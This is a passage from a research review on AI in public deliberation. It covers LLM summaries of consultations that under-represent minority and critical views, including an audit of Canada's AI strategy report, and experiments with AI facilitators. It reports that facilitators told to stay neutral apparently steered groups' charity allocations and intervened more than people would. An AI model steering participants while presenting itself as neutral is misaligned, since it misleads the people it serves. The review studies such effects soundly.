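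| Opinions that scored lower | Question | Gap | Gap in rating steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Their holders called them minority views | Tariffs | up to 0.08 | up to 0.64 |
| Their holders called them minority views | AI in people's lives | about 0.02 | 0.16 |
| Statistically unusual | Tariffs | 0.03 | 0.24 |
| Statistically unusual | AI in people's lives | 0.04 | 0.32 |
| Statistically unusual | All ten questions | 0.036 | 0.29 |
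| Chosen at random | Comparison | 0.001 to 0.002 | 0.01 to 0.02 |

A gap of 0.29 steps would result if about three in ten people with unusual opinions rated the summary one step lower than everyone else did. That is a real disadvantage but far from complete exclusion. The random groups were as small as the minority groups, so group size can't explain the gap. The gap across all ten questions was similar for all 18 models, between 0.031 and 0.040, so choosing a different model from this set would hardly have helped. All 18 date from 2025 or earlier, though, and newer models may do better.

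The models were also instructed to give "an overall summary of the comments", with percentages instead of absolute numbers, and were not prompted to look for minority views. The study therefore shows what models do by default. An official who also asked for less common views might get a different summary.

An early abstract of the study also reported order bias, meaning that a comment's place in the list affected how well the summary reflected it. The later version doesn't support this finding, although its introduction still mentions it. When Zhu and colleagues gave two models lists of 500 and 1,000 comments, how well the summaries reflected the comments varied along the list with no consistent pattern.

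#### How far to trust the judge

The people who held the minority opinions never rated the summaries, so the gaps are the judge's predictions of how they would have rated them. The judge is only moderately accurate. Its scores had a correlation of about 0.48 with people's ratings, so they account for roughly a quarter of the variation. Some of the rest is noise that no judge could predict, since only one person supplied each rating. General-purpose models did worse, and the best of them reached a correlation of about 0.20 with plain instructions.

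A correlation of 0.48 doesn't make the gaps meaningless, because random errors mostly cancel out over hundreds of opinions. A consistent error would be more serious. An opinion unlike all the others will usually be unlike a summary of them too. If the judge partly relies on shared wording, it will mark the summary down even when the summary includes the person's point in more general terms. This concern applies most to the statistically unusual opinions, which the researchers selected because their text was different. The gap on tariffs for people who said they were in the minority is harder to dismiss, though the other models showed smaller gaps.

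Organisers of another consultation couldn't reuse the judge without collecting new ratings on their own topic. On two new questions, about phones in schools and flexible working, its correlation with people's representativeness ratings fell to 0.20. If organisers have to collect ratings anyway, they could just ask participants directly.

#### Two minorities that barely overlap

The two methods mostly picked out different people. Of the participants whom at least one method counted as a minority on a question, both methods counted under 10%. That share would be about 5% for two unrelated groups that each contained a tenth of the participants, so thinking your opinion is unusual has little to do with writing an unusual one.

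One person who claimed to hold a minority view wrote that they weren't sure whether the tariffs would help or harm and that more data was needed, but many others had written much the same. Another person argued that tariffs were good for public discussion because they restart conversations about race. Hardly anyone else had said this, but the writer didn't consider it a minority view. A person who used AI to help ferment kombucha gave an unusual answer to the AI question.

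A good summary might treat these people differently. It could leave out the kombucha without harming anyone. Landemore would want to keep a contribution like the argument about race, since it might help others see the issue in a new way. The unsure person may belong to a large group that a summary misses because it sorts everyone into supporters and opponents. The gaps in the table combine these cases, so they include some omissions that a summary is supposed to make.

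Neither method isolates the most obvious minority, the people on the less popular side of the tariff question. The search for unusual opinions compared people only with others on their own side, and people can easily be wrong about which side is bigger. Zhu and colleagues recorded everyone's position, so they could have compared the two sides' scores directly.

### Canada asks about AI

In October 2025, the Canadian government department Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (ISED) asked the public what should go into a new national AI strategy. More than 11,300 people gave over 64,600 answers to 26 questions. ISED's *Engagements on Canada’s Next AI Strategy* (2026) summarises them. Models from Cohere, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google identified common themes, and human reviewers checked and refined the results. ISED called this "thorough, unbiased reporting in record time".

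BetaKit's *Canada’s new AI strategy is off to a bad start* quotes ISED's explanation that it paraphrased some of the models' output and copied some of it directly for the published report. Nobody outside the department can tell which sentences the models wrote, so an audit of the report can show what it left out but not whether a model or an official left it out.

The report barely indicates how many people held each view. It says that "many" expressed strong scepticism about generative AI, which could mean a tenth of them or two thirds. The Canadian technology news site BetaKit tried to fill this gap in *We ran the numbers on Canada’s AI consultation* by searching the answers for keywords. It found language about economic benefits in 35.6% of entries and language about harms in 34.6%.

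These figures are rough because, for example, the word "privacy" counted toward harms even if somebody was praising Canada's privacy laws. The report's eight headings follow the eight subjects of the consultation, so their order doesn't show what people cared about. BetaKit nevertheless suggests that the report made productivity look more important than it was, because AI adoption comes second and words about productivity appeared in only 21% of entries. The department could have settled such questions by publishing its own counts, as the British government did for benefit reform.

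### An audit and its revision

Mahajan checked two of the report's eight summaries, one on education and one on safety and public trust, each six sentences long. Mahajan scored each submission by its embedding similarity to the closest sentence in the summary.

A later abstract on the Living Library, a website that collects research on governance, reverses the audit's most striking result. In the April 2026 preprint, both official summaries did worse than six submissions picked at random, by 9.1% on education and 8.0% on trust. In the later abstract, the official summaries had higher average coverage than random text of exactly the same length, although whether the difference was statistically significant depended on the embedding model.

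The change in length probably explains much of the reversal. In the preprint, each random "sentence" was a whole submission, which joined a person's answers to up to three questions. Six submissions could contain far more text than six sentences of a government report, so they had more chances to resemble somebody's comment. Claims that the audit proved an AI-assisted summary was worse than chance rely on a comparison that Mahajan has since replaced.

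The preprint referred to 5,253 respondents, but the later abstract also clarifies that this was the number of submissions. They came from 2,861 people, most of whom wrote about both subjects.

The preprint's other headline was that the summaries "effectively excluded" 16.9% of participants on education and 15.3% on trust. These percentages say little about the summaries, because Mahajan drew the line one standard deviation below the average, where it catches about 16% of any bell-shaped distribution. Moving the line changes the percentages much as it would for any bell curve:

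| Cut-off below the average | Any bell-shaped distribution | Education | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half a standard deviation | 30.9% | 31.8% | 26.4% |
| One standard deviation | 15.9% | 16.9% | 15.3% |
| Two standard deviations | 2.3% | 1.6% | 4.6% |

### Critics near the bottom

The finding that held in both versions of the audit is that low scores are concentrated among people who criticise educational technology or who distrust technology and its oversight. Mahajan used software to sort the submissions on trust into seven clusters. The table shows five of them, with labels that a language model wrote after reading the ten most typical submissions in each.

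| Cluster | People | Average score | Below the cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distrust in technology and oversight | 193 | 0.309 | 88.1% |
| Trust through transparency and regulation | 251 | 0.414 | 50.2% |
| Rejection of AI and its implications | 321 | 0.447 | 33.0% |
| Building trust through education and regulation | 584 | 0.556 | 1.7% |
| Building public trust in AI | 503 | 0.648 | 0.0% |

The first three clusters contain 28% of the people who wrote about trust but about 95% of those below the cut-off. A bell curve can't explain this concentration, because it determines roughly how many people fall below the cut-off but not which ones. The same clusters also did badly when two other embedding models were used, though results for individual submissions often differed between models.

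The pattern is less clear than Mahajan's word "unambiguous" suggests. Half the members of the cluster on transparency and regulation fell below the cut-off, although the cluster doesn't sound hostile to AI and its label closely matches the summary's opening sentence, which bases public trust on "transparency, accountability and robust governance". Either the label describes the cluster poorly or the score misses something. On education, only 0.7% of a cluster of 304 people sceptical of AI in schools fell below the cut-off.

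Cluster size may also matter, since the three clusters with the lowest scores are the smallest in the table. A careful human limited to six sentences would probably start with the largest groups too. But cluster size depends on how the software divided people up. The clusters on distrust and rejection together contain 514 people, slightly more than the cluster on building public trust, where nobody fell below the threshold. A critical view with that much support arguably deserved a sentence in the summary.

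#### Left out, or put more mildly?

The last sentence of the summary on trust reports "strong skepticism toward generative AI" and demands for strict regulation and penalties. Someone who wants tougher rules for AI may feel represented by this, but someone who thinks no regulator can hold technology companies to account may not, because the sentence presents distrust as a request for more regulation. The similarity score can't distinguish these cases. Mahajan acknowledges the problem, giving the example of a comment that AI will destroy the teaching profession, which a summary might fairly report as a concern about job losses. A low similarity score is a reason to look closer, but it doesn't prove that a view is missing.

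The summary on education treats critics similarly. It lists "cognitive dependency" among people's concerns, then says these concerns reinforce the need for human-centred education. A parent who wants AI kept out of classrooms would recognise the worry but not the conclusion. Mahajan used a language model to check how the summary dealt with three pairs of opposing clusters, and the model rated two pairs as having both sides represented. In the third, the summary gave the case for workforce skills and left out the critique of educational technology.

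Summarising a summary removes more views. ISED's *Engagements on Canada's next AI strategy*, the web page that introduces the report, reduces each subject to a few bullet points. Under trust, it lists oversight, certification, the main risks, compliance and AI literacy, but omits the strong scepticism about generative AI and the report's statement that people were divided between optimism and scepticism. Nearly every point on the page is advice to the government on how to develop or use AI, so someone who reads only the page wouldn't learn that some people rejected AI. It is unclear from the page whether a person or a model made these cuts.

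Mahajan also argues that the summaries selected from the public's ideas instead of fairly compressing them. About 80% of the key phrases in the summaries also appeared in people's submissions, but only 13% to 18% of the key phrases in the submissions appeared in the summaries. Mahajan thinks a fair summary would make the two figures roughly equal. This argument doesn't work, because even a perfect six-sentence summary of thousands of comments would produce unequal figures. It would use only ideas that people had expressed, so the first figure would be close to 100%, but it would have no room for most of their phrases, so the second would be low.

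#### Opinion or writing style

Critics may have scored badly partly because of how they wrote. Submissions in the shortest fifth scored about 0.04 lower than comparable longer ones, and submissions with assertive words such as "must" and "essential" scored about 0.02 higher. The gap between the best and worst clusters in the table is 0.34, so length and assertiveness probably explain only a little of it.

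The same people tended to score badly on both subjects. Of the 2,392 people who wrote about both, 154 fell below the line each time, compared with about 54 expected if the two results were unrelated. Mahajan takes this as a sign that some people's writing style makes AI summaries likely to leave out their views. But people who distrust AI probably distrust it in schools as well as in government, so a consistent opinion would produce the same pattern. Comparing people who made the same point in different styles would help show whether style or opinion is responsible. The audit can't be used to judge how summaries treat French speakers, because Mahajan removed the submissions in French.

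### Keeping minority views in

The later version of the audit tests one remedy, quoting people. Software built extracts from some of the submissions, kept them to the length of the official summary, and scored them against submissions it hadn't used. The extracts had better coverage than the official summaries, both on average and for the people with the lowest scores. So the official summaries could have reflected more of what people wrote without being longer.

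Part of that advantage may come from style, since the extracts are in the public's own words. No participants rated the extracts, and an official can't tell from a handful of quotations how common each view is. An official could get some of the benefits of both by keeping the prose summary and adding a few verbatim comments from the clusters it covers worst.

Another remedy is to generate several summaries and keep the best, which researchers call reranking. Ri, Deas and McKeown (2025) tested this on collections of political opinion articles in *Reranking-based Generation for Unbiased Perspective Summarization*. A small model wrote nine summaries of the left's or the right's case on a topic. A second model scored each one for how many of the main arguments it included and whether it added anything the articles didn't support, and the system kept the highest-scoring summary. The researchers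 also used these scores to train the first model to write better summaries. Human readers checked how many of the articles' key points the summaries contained.

| Method | Share of key points included | Share of the summary's points that were in the articles |
|---|---|---|
| One plain summary | 34.7% | 64.2% |
| Best of nine | 41.0% | 67.3% |
| Best of nine, with training | 43.7% | 72.4% |

Reranking reduced omissions much more than having the model criticise and revise its own summary, or having several copies of the model debate it. But even the reranked summaries missed an average of 2.5 key points each and included only 1.7.

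The test used a model far weaker than those now available, and each collection had only about five short documents per side. It also did not measure whether rare points were covered less well than common ones. In a consultation, reranking would protect minority views only if the score rewarded including them. A score based on the number of views would protect them better than one based on the share of people covered. The audit of questions for expert panels by De and colleagues is encouraging because keeping the best of 100 lists worked well with a score based on whether large groups were left out.

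Participants could also check the summary themselves. This has worked in small groups using the Habermas Machine, where the statements gave more weight to minority opinions after people criticised a first draft. For large consultations, Mahajan has built a tool that can give each participant a page showing whether the summary reflects their submission. Officials can also use it to revise a draft and see how the scores change. Mahajan describes these features but doesn't test whether people use them or whether the summaries improve.

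Asking participants to point to the sentence that contains their view and explain what it gets wrong would reveal more than a general question about approval. Approval alone isn't enough, because leaving people's opinions out barely lowered it in the test by Bakker and colleagues. However, people who distrust the government may not come back to answer, and judging by the Canadian evidence, their answers are among those that matter most.

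### The missing comparison

Gudiño-Rosero's study of Swiss parties comes closest to comparing AI and human summaries. But it used simulated lawmakers and compared the AI's statements with press releases, so it provides little evidence of how a model compares with an analyst who is trying to be fair. The check of Britain's Consult tool doesn't provide that comparison either, because reviewers corrected the model's themes instead of writing their own.

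The finding that would settle the question is how often a view of a given size gets into a summary, depending on who writes it. Suppose human analysts and a model each summarise 100 sets of comments at the same length, and every set contains one critical view and one supportive view that 7% of people hold. That is the share of people in Canada's distrust cluster. The number of summaries that mention each view could come out in several ways:

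| Possible result | Humans, critical view | Humans, supportive view | Model, critical view | Model, supportive view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short summaries are the problem | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| The model drops rare views | 60 | 60 | 30 | 30 |
| The model drops critical views | 60 | 60 | 30 | 60 |
| Everyone drops critical views | 30 | 60 | 30 | 60 |

In the first case, summaries would need to be longer, whoever writes them. In the second, the AI would be homogenising views, which would confirm the warning about Polis. In the third, the model would be introducing a bias against critics, and officials would need to correct for it or stop using the model for contested subjects. In the fourth, replacing the model with human analysts wouldn't help. The existing studies can't distinguish these cases, because they have no human-written summaries and didn't compare critical and supportive views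 of equal size.

A first attempt could start with Canada, where ISED has published the submissions. Independent analysts could write their own six sentences on trust without seeing the official ones. If most of them included a sentence on the view that no oversight of AI can be trusted, that would be strong evidence that the official process lost a view ordinary human analysts would have kept. ISED would also have to release the models' original output to show whether the models or the officials dropped it.

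## Whether live AI facilitation changes what groups say, decide and believe

An AI facilitator, unlike a summary, works while people are still talking, so it can change what they say next, what they decide and what they believe afterwards. Experiments so far give little sign that facilitators make people agree more, but one suggests that a facilitator can change what people agree on.

### Dividing $7,200 among charities

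Parisi, Thain and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation*, had groups of three divide real money, $7,200 in all, among nine charities. In each of three rounds, participants privately split a budget among three of the charities, discussed it by text for five minutes, then privately split it again. Groups that agreed more had more influence on the final donations, so participants had a reason to seek agreement.

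One study, with 204 people, compared Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude 4.5 Haiku and GPT-5 mini, each given only a minimal prompt. The other, with 675 people, used only Gemini. Each of its groups had one round with no facilitator, one with a facilitator that summarised the discussion, and one with a facilitator that watched for problems, such as one person dominating or everyone agreeing without giving reasons.

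The researchers measured agreement with a statistic called Krippendorff's alpha. Three people splitting money among three charities produce nine figures, and the formula is:

alpha = 1 − (average squared difference between people's figures for the same charity) / (average squared difference between any two of the nine figures)

They rescaled this to run from 0 to 100. The table shows averages per round from the larger study.

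| | No facilitator | Summarising AI | Problem-spotting AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in agreement | 28.9 | 31.8 | 26.4 |
| Messages from the three people | 15.0 | 14.0 | 14.0 |
| Words from the three people | 134 | 128 | 132 |
| Words from the AI | 0 | 186 | 120 |
| Inequality (variance in messages per person) | 2.22 | 2.39 | 2.14 |
| "I felt heard and understood" (1 to 5) | 4.5 | 4.4 | 4.4 |

Agreement rose slightly more with the summarising facilitator than without one, and slightly less with the problem-spotting one. Chance could explain both differences.

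The agreement score can be misleadingly low when people favour an even split. If three people choose 34/33/33, 33/34/33 and 33/33/34, they agree almost perfectly but score 0, because their figures for any one charity vary more than all nine figures do together. The result doesn't depend on this flaw, since the researchers also found little difference between the conditions when they measured how far people's allocations moved toward each other.

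A bigger limitation is that a facilitator had little room to increase agreement, because at least half of the rounds without one ended in complete agreement. The task also involved little conflict, since everyone had the same information and nobody stood to gain from any particular charity.

#### The same agreement on a different split

The facilitators seemed to change where some of the money went. After talking with the problem-spotting facilitator, people gave the Global Fund for Women 5.5 percentage points less of the round's budget than people who had discussed it without AI. With the summarising facilitator, they gave it 3.8 points less. The larger shift is about a sixth of the 33 points each charity would get in an even split.

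Both facilitators had instructions to stay neutral, and the summarising one also had instructions not to suggest allocations. Parisi and colleagues think the facilitators steered people by repeating what participants had proposed. Suppose three people would have settled on a 40/30/30 split between three charities. Early on, one of them suggests 60/20/20 and would have dropped the idea, but the facilitator lists it as one of two proposals. The group then compromises on 50/25/25. Everybody agrees completely in both cases, so a measure of agreement shows no effect, even though the first charity's share has risen by ten points.

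This skews opinions without homogenising them. They end up no closer together than they would have been, but the facilitator has changed which views shaped them. That isn't necessarily unfair, since an idea the facilitator repeats may have deserved more attention than the group was giving it. But participants who think the facilitator is neutral have no reason to watch for this influence.

The evidence for steering is weaker than the evidence that agreement didn't change much. The researchers hadn't planned the steering analysis. They compared both facilitators with the same unfacilitated rounds, and only about 75 groups discussed each charity without AI. If those groups happened to like the Global Fund for Women, both facilitators would appear to have turned people against it. Comparing how much each person's allocation changed during the discussion would guard against this.

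Parisi and colleagues found bigger shifts for charities on which people's allocations varied more, as they would expect if facilitators were drawing attention to unusual proposals, but random differences are also bigger where allocations vary more. Researchers could test the explanation directly by comparing a facilitator that repeats people's figures with one that may discuss only their reasons.

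The study also can't rule out another kind of homogenisation, because it measured how people divided the money and didn't count the distinct reasons they gave. A group might split the budget as it would have without AI but consider fewer arguments.

#### Feeling included

More than two-thirds of participants preferred having an AI facilitator. Random choice would have produced about two-thirds, because two of the three options included one. Many participants still preferred to talk without AI, and 239 of their comments mentioned that the group already agreed.

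People who preferred a facilitator often said it made the discussion more inclusive. One wrote that it "made sure everyone was heard". Across the two facilitators, 196 comments praised this inclusiveness, compared with 141 for the summaries and 134 for the questions. But messages were divided about as unequally among participants with AI as without it, and people sent slightly fewer messages overall.

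Parisi and colleagues call this an "illusion of inclusion". That may be too strong, because counting messages is a crude test of inclusion. Someone who sends two messages may be better included if the facilitator makes the others respond to them. But in ratings given right after each round, participants felt heard about equally in all three conditions. The comments praising inclusiveness came from people explaining why they preferred AI, so they don't represent everyone.

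In the smaller study, choosing the facilitator that participants liked best would have meant choosing one that left them less room to talk. GPT-5 mini wrote nearly six times as many words as the three people in the group combined, and Gemini nearly five times as many. Participants preferred both to Claude Haiku, which wrote much less and whose groups said the most.

### More facts without better decisions

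Facilitation can draw out quiet people when it addresses them directly. In an experiment reported in *Bringing Everyone to the Table*, Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues (2026) asked people in 281 groups of five to choose one of three fictional cities to host a sporting event. Each participant saw only some of the 30 facts about the cities. The researchers counted a favourable fact as 1, a neutral one as 0 and an unfavourable one as −1, which gave totals across all 30 facts of 6 for Eldoron, 2 for Myloria and 0 for Cragnio.

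The researchers divided the facts so that everyone started out favouring the wrong city, Myloria. It scored 3 on each person's own facts, while the other cities scored 1 or 2. Group members could discover that Eldoron was better only by sharing their facts. Psychologists call this a hidden profile task.

Each group had ten minutes to talk under one of four conditions. Some groups had no help, and some saw an opening message encouraging them to share information. Others had a human facilitator, who was just a sixth participant with brief instructions. The rest had GPT-4o as their facilitator, which posted every 90 seconds and whenever somebody addressed it. Neither the human facilitators nor GPT-4o knew any of the facts.

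| Condition | Everyone added a new fact | The facts mentioned favoured Eldoron | The group chose Eldoron |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 39% | 60% | 31% |
| Opening message | 44% | 48% | 21% |
| Human facilitator | 47% | 47% | 30% |
| AI facilitator | 61% | 63% | 23% |

Groups with the AI mentioned 2.9 more facts than groups with no help and 2.5 more than groups with a human facilitator, without sending more messages. The least active members contributed more than usual, but the most active did not.

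The AI probably achieved this by calling on people by name. It did so in 68% of its messages, compared with 25% for human facilitators, nearly a quarter of whom never did. One participant said the AI got people who "didn't talk much" to speak up, but another felt singled out.

The extra facts didn't clearly improve decisions. In 63% of the groups with AI, the facts people mentioned favored Eldoron on balance, but only 23% of groups chose it. Groups seem to have given more weight to information about Myloria than to information about the other cities, perhaps because people had already formed an opinion. With 70 or 71 groups in each condition, chance could explain the differences in the last column, and the study could have missed a moderate improvement or decline.

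This complicates Landemore's reason for valuing diversity, because an unusual contribution can improve a group's thinking only if the others use it. Alsobay and colleagues suggest alternating between collecting information and evaluating it, so that people stop to reconsider before they hear more. The ArgumentBot experiments also got groups to mention more points, but didn't test whether the groups' decisions improved.

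The two experiments differ on whether AI evens out participation, but Parisi and colleagues counted messages, while Alsobay and colleagues counted new facts. Members of the charity groups also all had the same information, so a quiet member wasn't withholding a fact that only they knew. Neither experiment shows whether an AI facilitator would get somebody to voice an unpopular opinion, which takes more courage than sharing a fact about a city.

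### When to stay quiet

A facilitator also influences a discussion by how often it interrupts. In *To Facilitate or Not to Facilitate*, Tsirmpas, Korre and Pavlopoulos (2026) showed six-comment excerpts from real discussions to six language models and ten computational social science researchers. Each judged whether a facilitator should encourage good behaviour, discourage bad behaviour or stay out.

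The people usually preferred to stay out, while the models were far more likely to step in, mainly to offer encouragement. In 36 of the 721 usable excerpts, no person agreed with the majority of the models. In the five excerpts where the models agreed most, the people in the discussion were mostly telling stories or exchanging views without arguing. One was a conversation about gender, education and changes in the job market. Tsirmpas and colleagues suspect that the models treated calm conversation as a chance to praise people.

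The models also tended to agree with each other more than the people did, so replacing one with another might not help. A facilitator that intervenes often could bring the same habits to many forums, such as praising polite participants. This praise might discourage blunter participants, although the study didn't test how people respond to interventions.

The people in this study weren't professional facilitators, and they disagreed among themselves. A facilitator in a live discussion would also know what happened before the last six comments. The models were small or old by current standards, and included versions of Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5. They also didn't favor intervention on every task. When Tsirmpas and colleagues had them predict when the original facilitators had spoken, several hardly ever predicted an intervention in debates and radio discussions.

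Developers may be able to train an AI facilitator to speak less often. In *Learning to GUIDE the Group*, Liu, Kuo and colleagues (2026) had a model study AI-facilitated conversations, write rules for when and how to intervene, and revise them using another model's judgements. They then used the model with 154 groups of three, who discussed a policy, negotiated over money and agreed on a charity. The model spoke about 25% less often than AI facilitators with prompts hand-written by the researchers. Participants reported feeling more comfortable speaking and experiencing less friction.

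The groups with handwritten prompts had taken part in an earlier stage of the project, so the improvement could be partly due to differences between the participants. Members of the same group also gave more similar ratings with the new facilitator, which Liu and colleagues suggest could mean it treated people more equally. But the charity experiments show why such ratings need to be checked against what people said.

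### What people believe afterwards

In *DeliberationBench*, Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) studied beliefs by comparing conversations with AI to Deliberative Polls. They argue that most people, whatever side they are on, can accept a poll's balanced briefings and small-group discussions as a legitimate way to change minds. If talking to a model changes opinions in a similar way, that is some reason to think its influence is benign.

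The study used 65 proposals from four American polls held between 2019 and 2023, on subjects such as taxes, voting, energy and how chatbots should behave. A new sample of 4,088 Americans rated some of these proposals from 0 to 10, talked to one of six models, and then rated the same proposals again. The models included GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Three quarters of participants discussed the proposals, and a control group talked about travel.

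The average opinion on each proposal tended to move in the same direction after conversations with AI as it had in the polls. The control group showed no such pattern, so discussing the issues probably produced it. All six models had similar effects on opinions, even though participants enjoyed some much more than others.

But the average doesn't show how the spread of opinions changed. Suppose four people rate a proposal 2, 4, 6 and 8. One discussion might change their ratings to 5, 6, 6 and 7, while a different one might change them to 2, 5, 8 and 9. The average rises from 5 to 6 in both cases, but opinions move closer together in the first and further apart in the second.

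In the study, the standard deviation of opinions fell by 0.13 in the polls but rose by about 0.1 after conversations with AI. The gap between the average Democrat and the average Republican shrank by 0.31 points in the polls but hardly changed after the conversations. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that models may be more likely than a political opponent to tell people what they want to hear, but they haven't tested this.

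The increase in spread is uncertain, because it wasn't clearly larger than in the control group. Still, the result doesn't support the fear that talking to a model makes everyone think alike. It is weak evidence about AI moderators, because each person talked to the model alone. Members of a group would all read the same messages from the facilitator, which could push them in the same direction.

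A similar change in average opinion also doesn't show that people changed their minds for similar reasons. A confident but false claim could raise support for a proposal as much as a good argument would. To check, researchers would need to ask people what changed their minds and assess whether those reasons are sound.

### Moving together or changing places

The Deliberative Polls themselves don't always bring people closer together. Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Polarization*, point out that opinions can also converge by the same amount in very different ways. Suppose four residents rate a plan for later buses:

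| Resident | Before | After, if everyone moves halfway to the average | After, if people change places |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1 | 3 | 6 |
| Ben | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| Chloe | 7 | 6 | 3 |
| Dev | 9 | 7 | 4 |

Both discussions end with ratings of 3, 4, 6 and 7, so every measure of spread gives the same result. But in the first, the residents stayed in the same order from most opposed to most supportive, as they might if they were only softening their answers to fit in. In the second, Ana and Ben came to support the plan, and Chloe and Dev turned against it.

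To tell these apart, Goyal and colleagues use Kendall's tau:

tau = (pairs of people who keep their order − pairs who swap) / all pairs

Four residents make six pairs. If they all move halfway to the average, every pair keeps its order and tau is 1. If they instead change places so that two pairs keep their order and four swap, tau is (2 − 4)/6 = −0.33.

Goyal and colleagues applied this to two large online deliberations on the Stanford platform. The first, in 2022, involved 6,342 people in 32 countries and a survey of 71 questions about online spaces. The second, in 2023, involved 1,529 people and a survey of 44 questions about generative AI. Control groups answered the same surveys without any briefing or discussion.

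Tau was typically 0.25 for people who deliberated and 0.30 for the control group in 2022, and 0.33 and 0.39 respectively in 2023. In both years, people who deliberated were reordered more than the control group on over 90% of the questions, but the difference was modest. Much of the reordering would have happened without deliberation, since people rarely give exactly the same answers twice.

Opinions in the control groups moved closer together on nearly every question, even though these groups had discussed nothing. Answering a survey twice seems to be enough to narrow the range of answers. A study without a control group that surveyed people before and after an AI-moderated discussion could easily misattribute this narrowing to the AI. Among participants who deliberated, opinions moved further apart on 28 of the 71 questions in 2022 and 4 of the 44 in 2023.

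Goyal and colleagues suggest that reordering may be a sign of people engaging with arguments. It doesn't prove this, because tau would also have fallen if a long event had left people tired and they had answered more randomly. People can also change their minds for good reasons without changing their order. If all four residents found out that later buses would cost half what they had expected, each might raise their rating by a point, and tau would still be 1.

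### When convergence is learning

Convergence counts as learning if people move because they have understood something they would still accept on reflection, and as loss if they drop a view, or stop voicing it, without being given a good reason. Measures of opinion alone can't distinguish the two, whether they track the average, spread or order of opinions.

The hidden profile task avoids this problem because it has a best answer. In 254 of the 281 groups, everyone named the same city as the group's decision, but fewer than a third of all groups picked the best city, so most of the groups that agreed had chosen the wrong one. Public questions rarely have a best answer that researchers know in advance, so researchers have to examine how people reached their views.

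Goyal and colleagues did this with transcripts from a third event, where 617 people from American colleges and universities met in 116 groups. A language model assessed how far each statement supported a proposal, whether it gave an example or anecdote, and whether it added anything new. Groups moved further toward the view they heard most if speakers supported it with examples, but new ideas made no detectable difference. People who hadn't spoken about the proposal also moved toward the view they heard most.

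This only loosely fits the hopeful view that reasons change minds, because a vivid anecdote can mislead people as easily as inform them. The study also didn't vary the arguments experimentally, so people who were already changing their minds after reading the briefing might have voiced more support and given more examples. The finding about new ideas suggests that systems that supply missing arguments may not change many minds just by mentioning a new point.

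Researchers have also tried using AI before a discussion instead of during it. In *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*, Li, Qian and colleagues (2026) assigned 1,173 people to one of three seven-minute activities before they discussed a policy in groups of three. Some talked to an AI that asked about their views, others answered similar questions in writing, and the rest watched an unrelated video. The AI asked people to separate what they knew from what they assumed and to imagine how somebody might disagree.

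After participants talked with an AI, their discussions scored moderately higher on measures such as justifying claims and respecting counterarguments. The benefit appeared in groups whose members disagreed at the start. The same model that talked with participants also graded their discussions, so it may have favoured arguments in its own style, although checks by another model and by people supported its grades.

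Opinions changed by about the same amount overall in all three conditions, which is some evidence against steering. But among people who had talked to the AI, more of the change happened before the discussion. During the discussion, the gap between the most extreme opinions in their groups narrowed by 0.56 points on a seven-point scale, compared with 0.37 points for people who had watched the video. This narrowing could reflect learning, since better reasons accompanied it, or the AI may have led people to think about the issue in the same terms before they met. Counting the distinct arguments in each discussion would help Li and colleagues distinguish between these explanations.

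Groups in the Habermas Machine trials also ended up less divided, and the same question applies to them. Grisold and Schneider (2026) suggest in *GenAI as an 'Invisible Hand' in Opinion Dynamics* that a model may have more influence when people hear few other views. They simulated 50,000 discussions with language models playing all the people. A neutral AI changed the average rating by 0.12 points on a five-point scale in like-minded groups and 0.07 in mixed ones. Grisold and Schneider call the idea speculative because they didn't vary the range of views separately from other features of the groups. It also still needs to be tested with people.

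### The comparison with trained facilitators

None of these experiments compared an AI with a trained human facilitator in a live discussion. Parisi and colleagues compared AI facilitation with no facilitation. Liu and colleagues compared AI with other AI, and the Delft study compared two AI systems. Alsobay and colleagues used human facilitators, but they were ordinary participants new to the job. The Finnish trial of the Stanford platform included human moderators, but it doesn't show whether they drew out a wider range of arguments.

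The gap matters most for steering. A human facilitator who repeats everyone's proposals might shift money between charities just as much as the AI did. If so, the solution would be to change how both human and AI facilitators summarise. If trained people avoided the problem, organisers would have a reason to prefer them, or to find out what they do differently and build it into the AI.

Parisi and colleagues argue that comparing the AI with a human facilitator would be too expensive for short discussions, and that five-minute meetings rarely have a facilitator anyway. That is a fair reason to compare the AI with no facilitator for quick work meetings, but not for citizens' assemblies, where professional facilitators are common.

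The cost also looks manageable. According to Alsobay and colleagues, professional facilitators in the United States typically charge $1,500 to $3,000 a day. At 20 minutes per session, one facilitator could guide 70 groups in about three days, for $4,500 to $9,000. The participants in their experiment cost about $5,500. Researchers would need to split those days among several facilitators, since a single facilitator who was unusually good or bad could distort the result.

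## Whether AI moderators serve all groups of people equally

An AI moderator can keep every view in a discussion and still serve some participants badly. Equity here means that the moderator interprets, keeps and weighs everyone's words equally accurately.

Suppose 60 of 100 residents want later buses, and 20 of those 60 are night-shift workers writing in their second language. One writes, "Last bus finish before my work finish." The model misclassifies all 20 workers' comments as requests for the last bus to leave earlier, which is the opposite of what they asked for. No viewpoint is missing from the summary, though, because the other 40 people asked for later buses in standard English.

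A summary can also treat all language groups alike and still leave out a view. This would happen if a tenth of each group wanted step-free stops and the summary didn't mention it.

### Comments mistaken for abuse

A filter can remove a comment before anyone reads it. Sap and colleagues showed in 2019 that tweets in African American English were more likely to be labelled offensive, as Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) recount in *Rejected Dialects*. The dialect has a consistent grammar and over 30 million speakers. Part of the problem was the training data, because software learns from people's labels, which can carry the same bias.

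Commercial filters have had related faults. In *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) sent about five million queries to five services from OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Google. The services often relied on words for groups, such as "black", to predict hate speech. They wrongly flagged replies that challenged hateful posts, reclaimed slurs, and content about Black, Jewish, Muslim and LGBTQIA+ people. They also missed hateful posts that avoided obvious keywords, especially posts about LGBTQIA+ people. A platform using these services might therefore remove an LGBTQIA+ person's reply to an insult but leave the insult up.

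OpenAI's and Amazon's services did slightly better than the others. The audit is already old, since the only model dates it lists are from 2023. It also tested dedicated filters, and a current language model that reads the whole conversation may make fewer of these mistakes, but someone would need to run the same test to find out.

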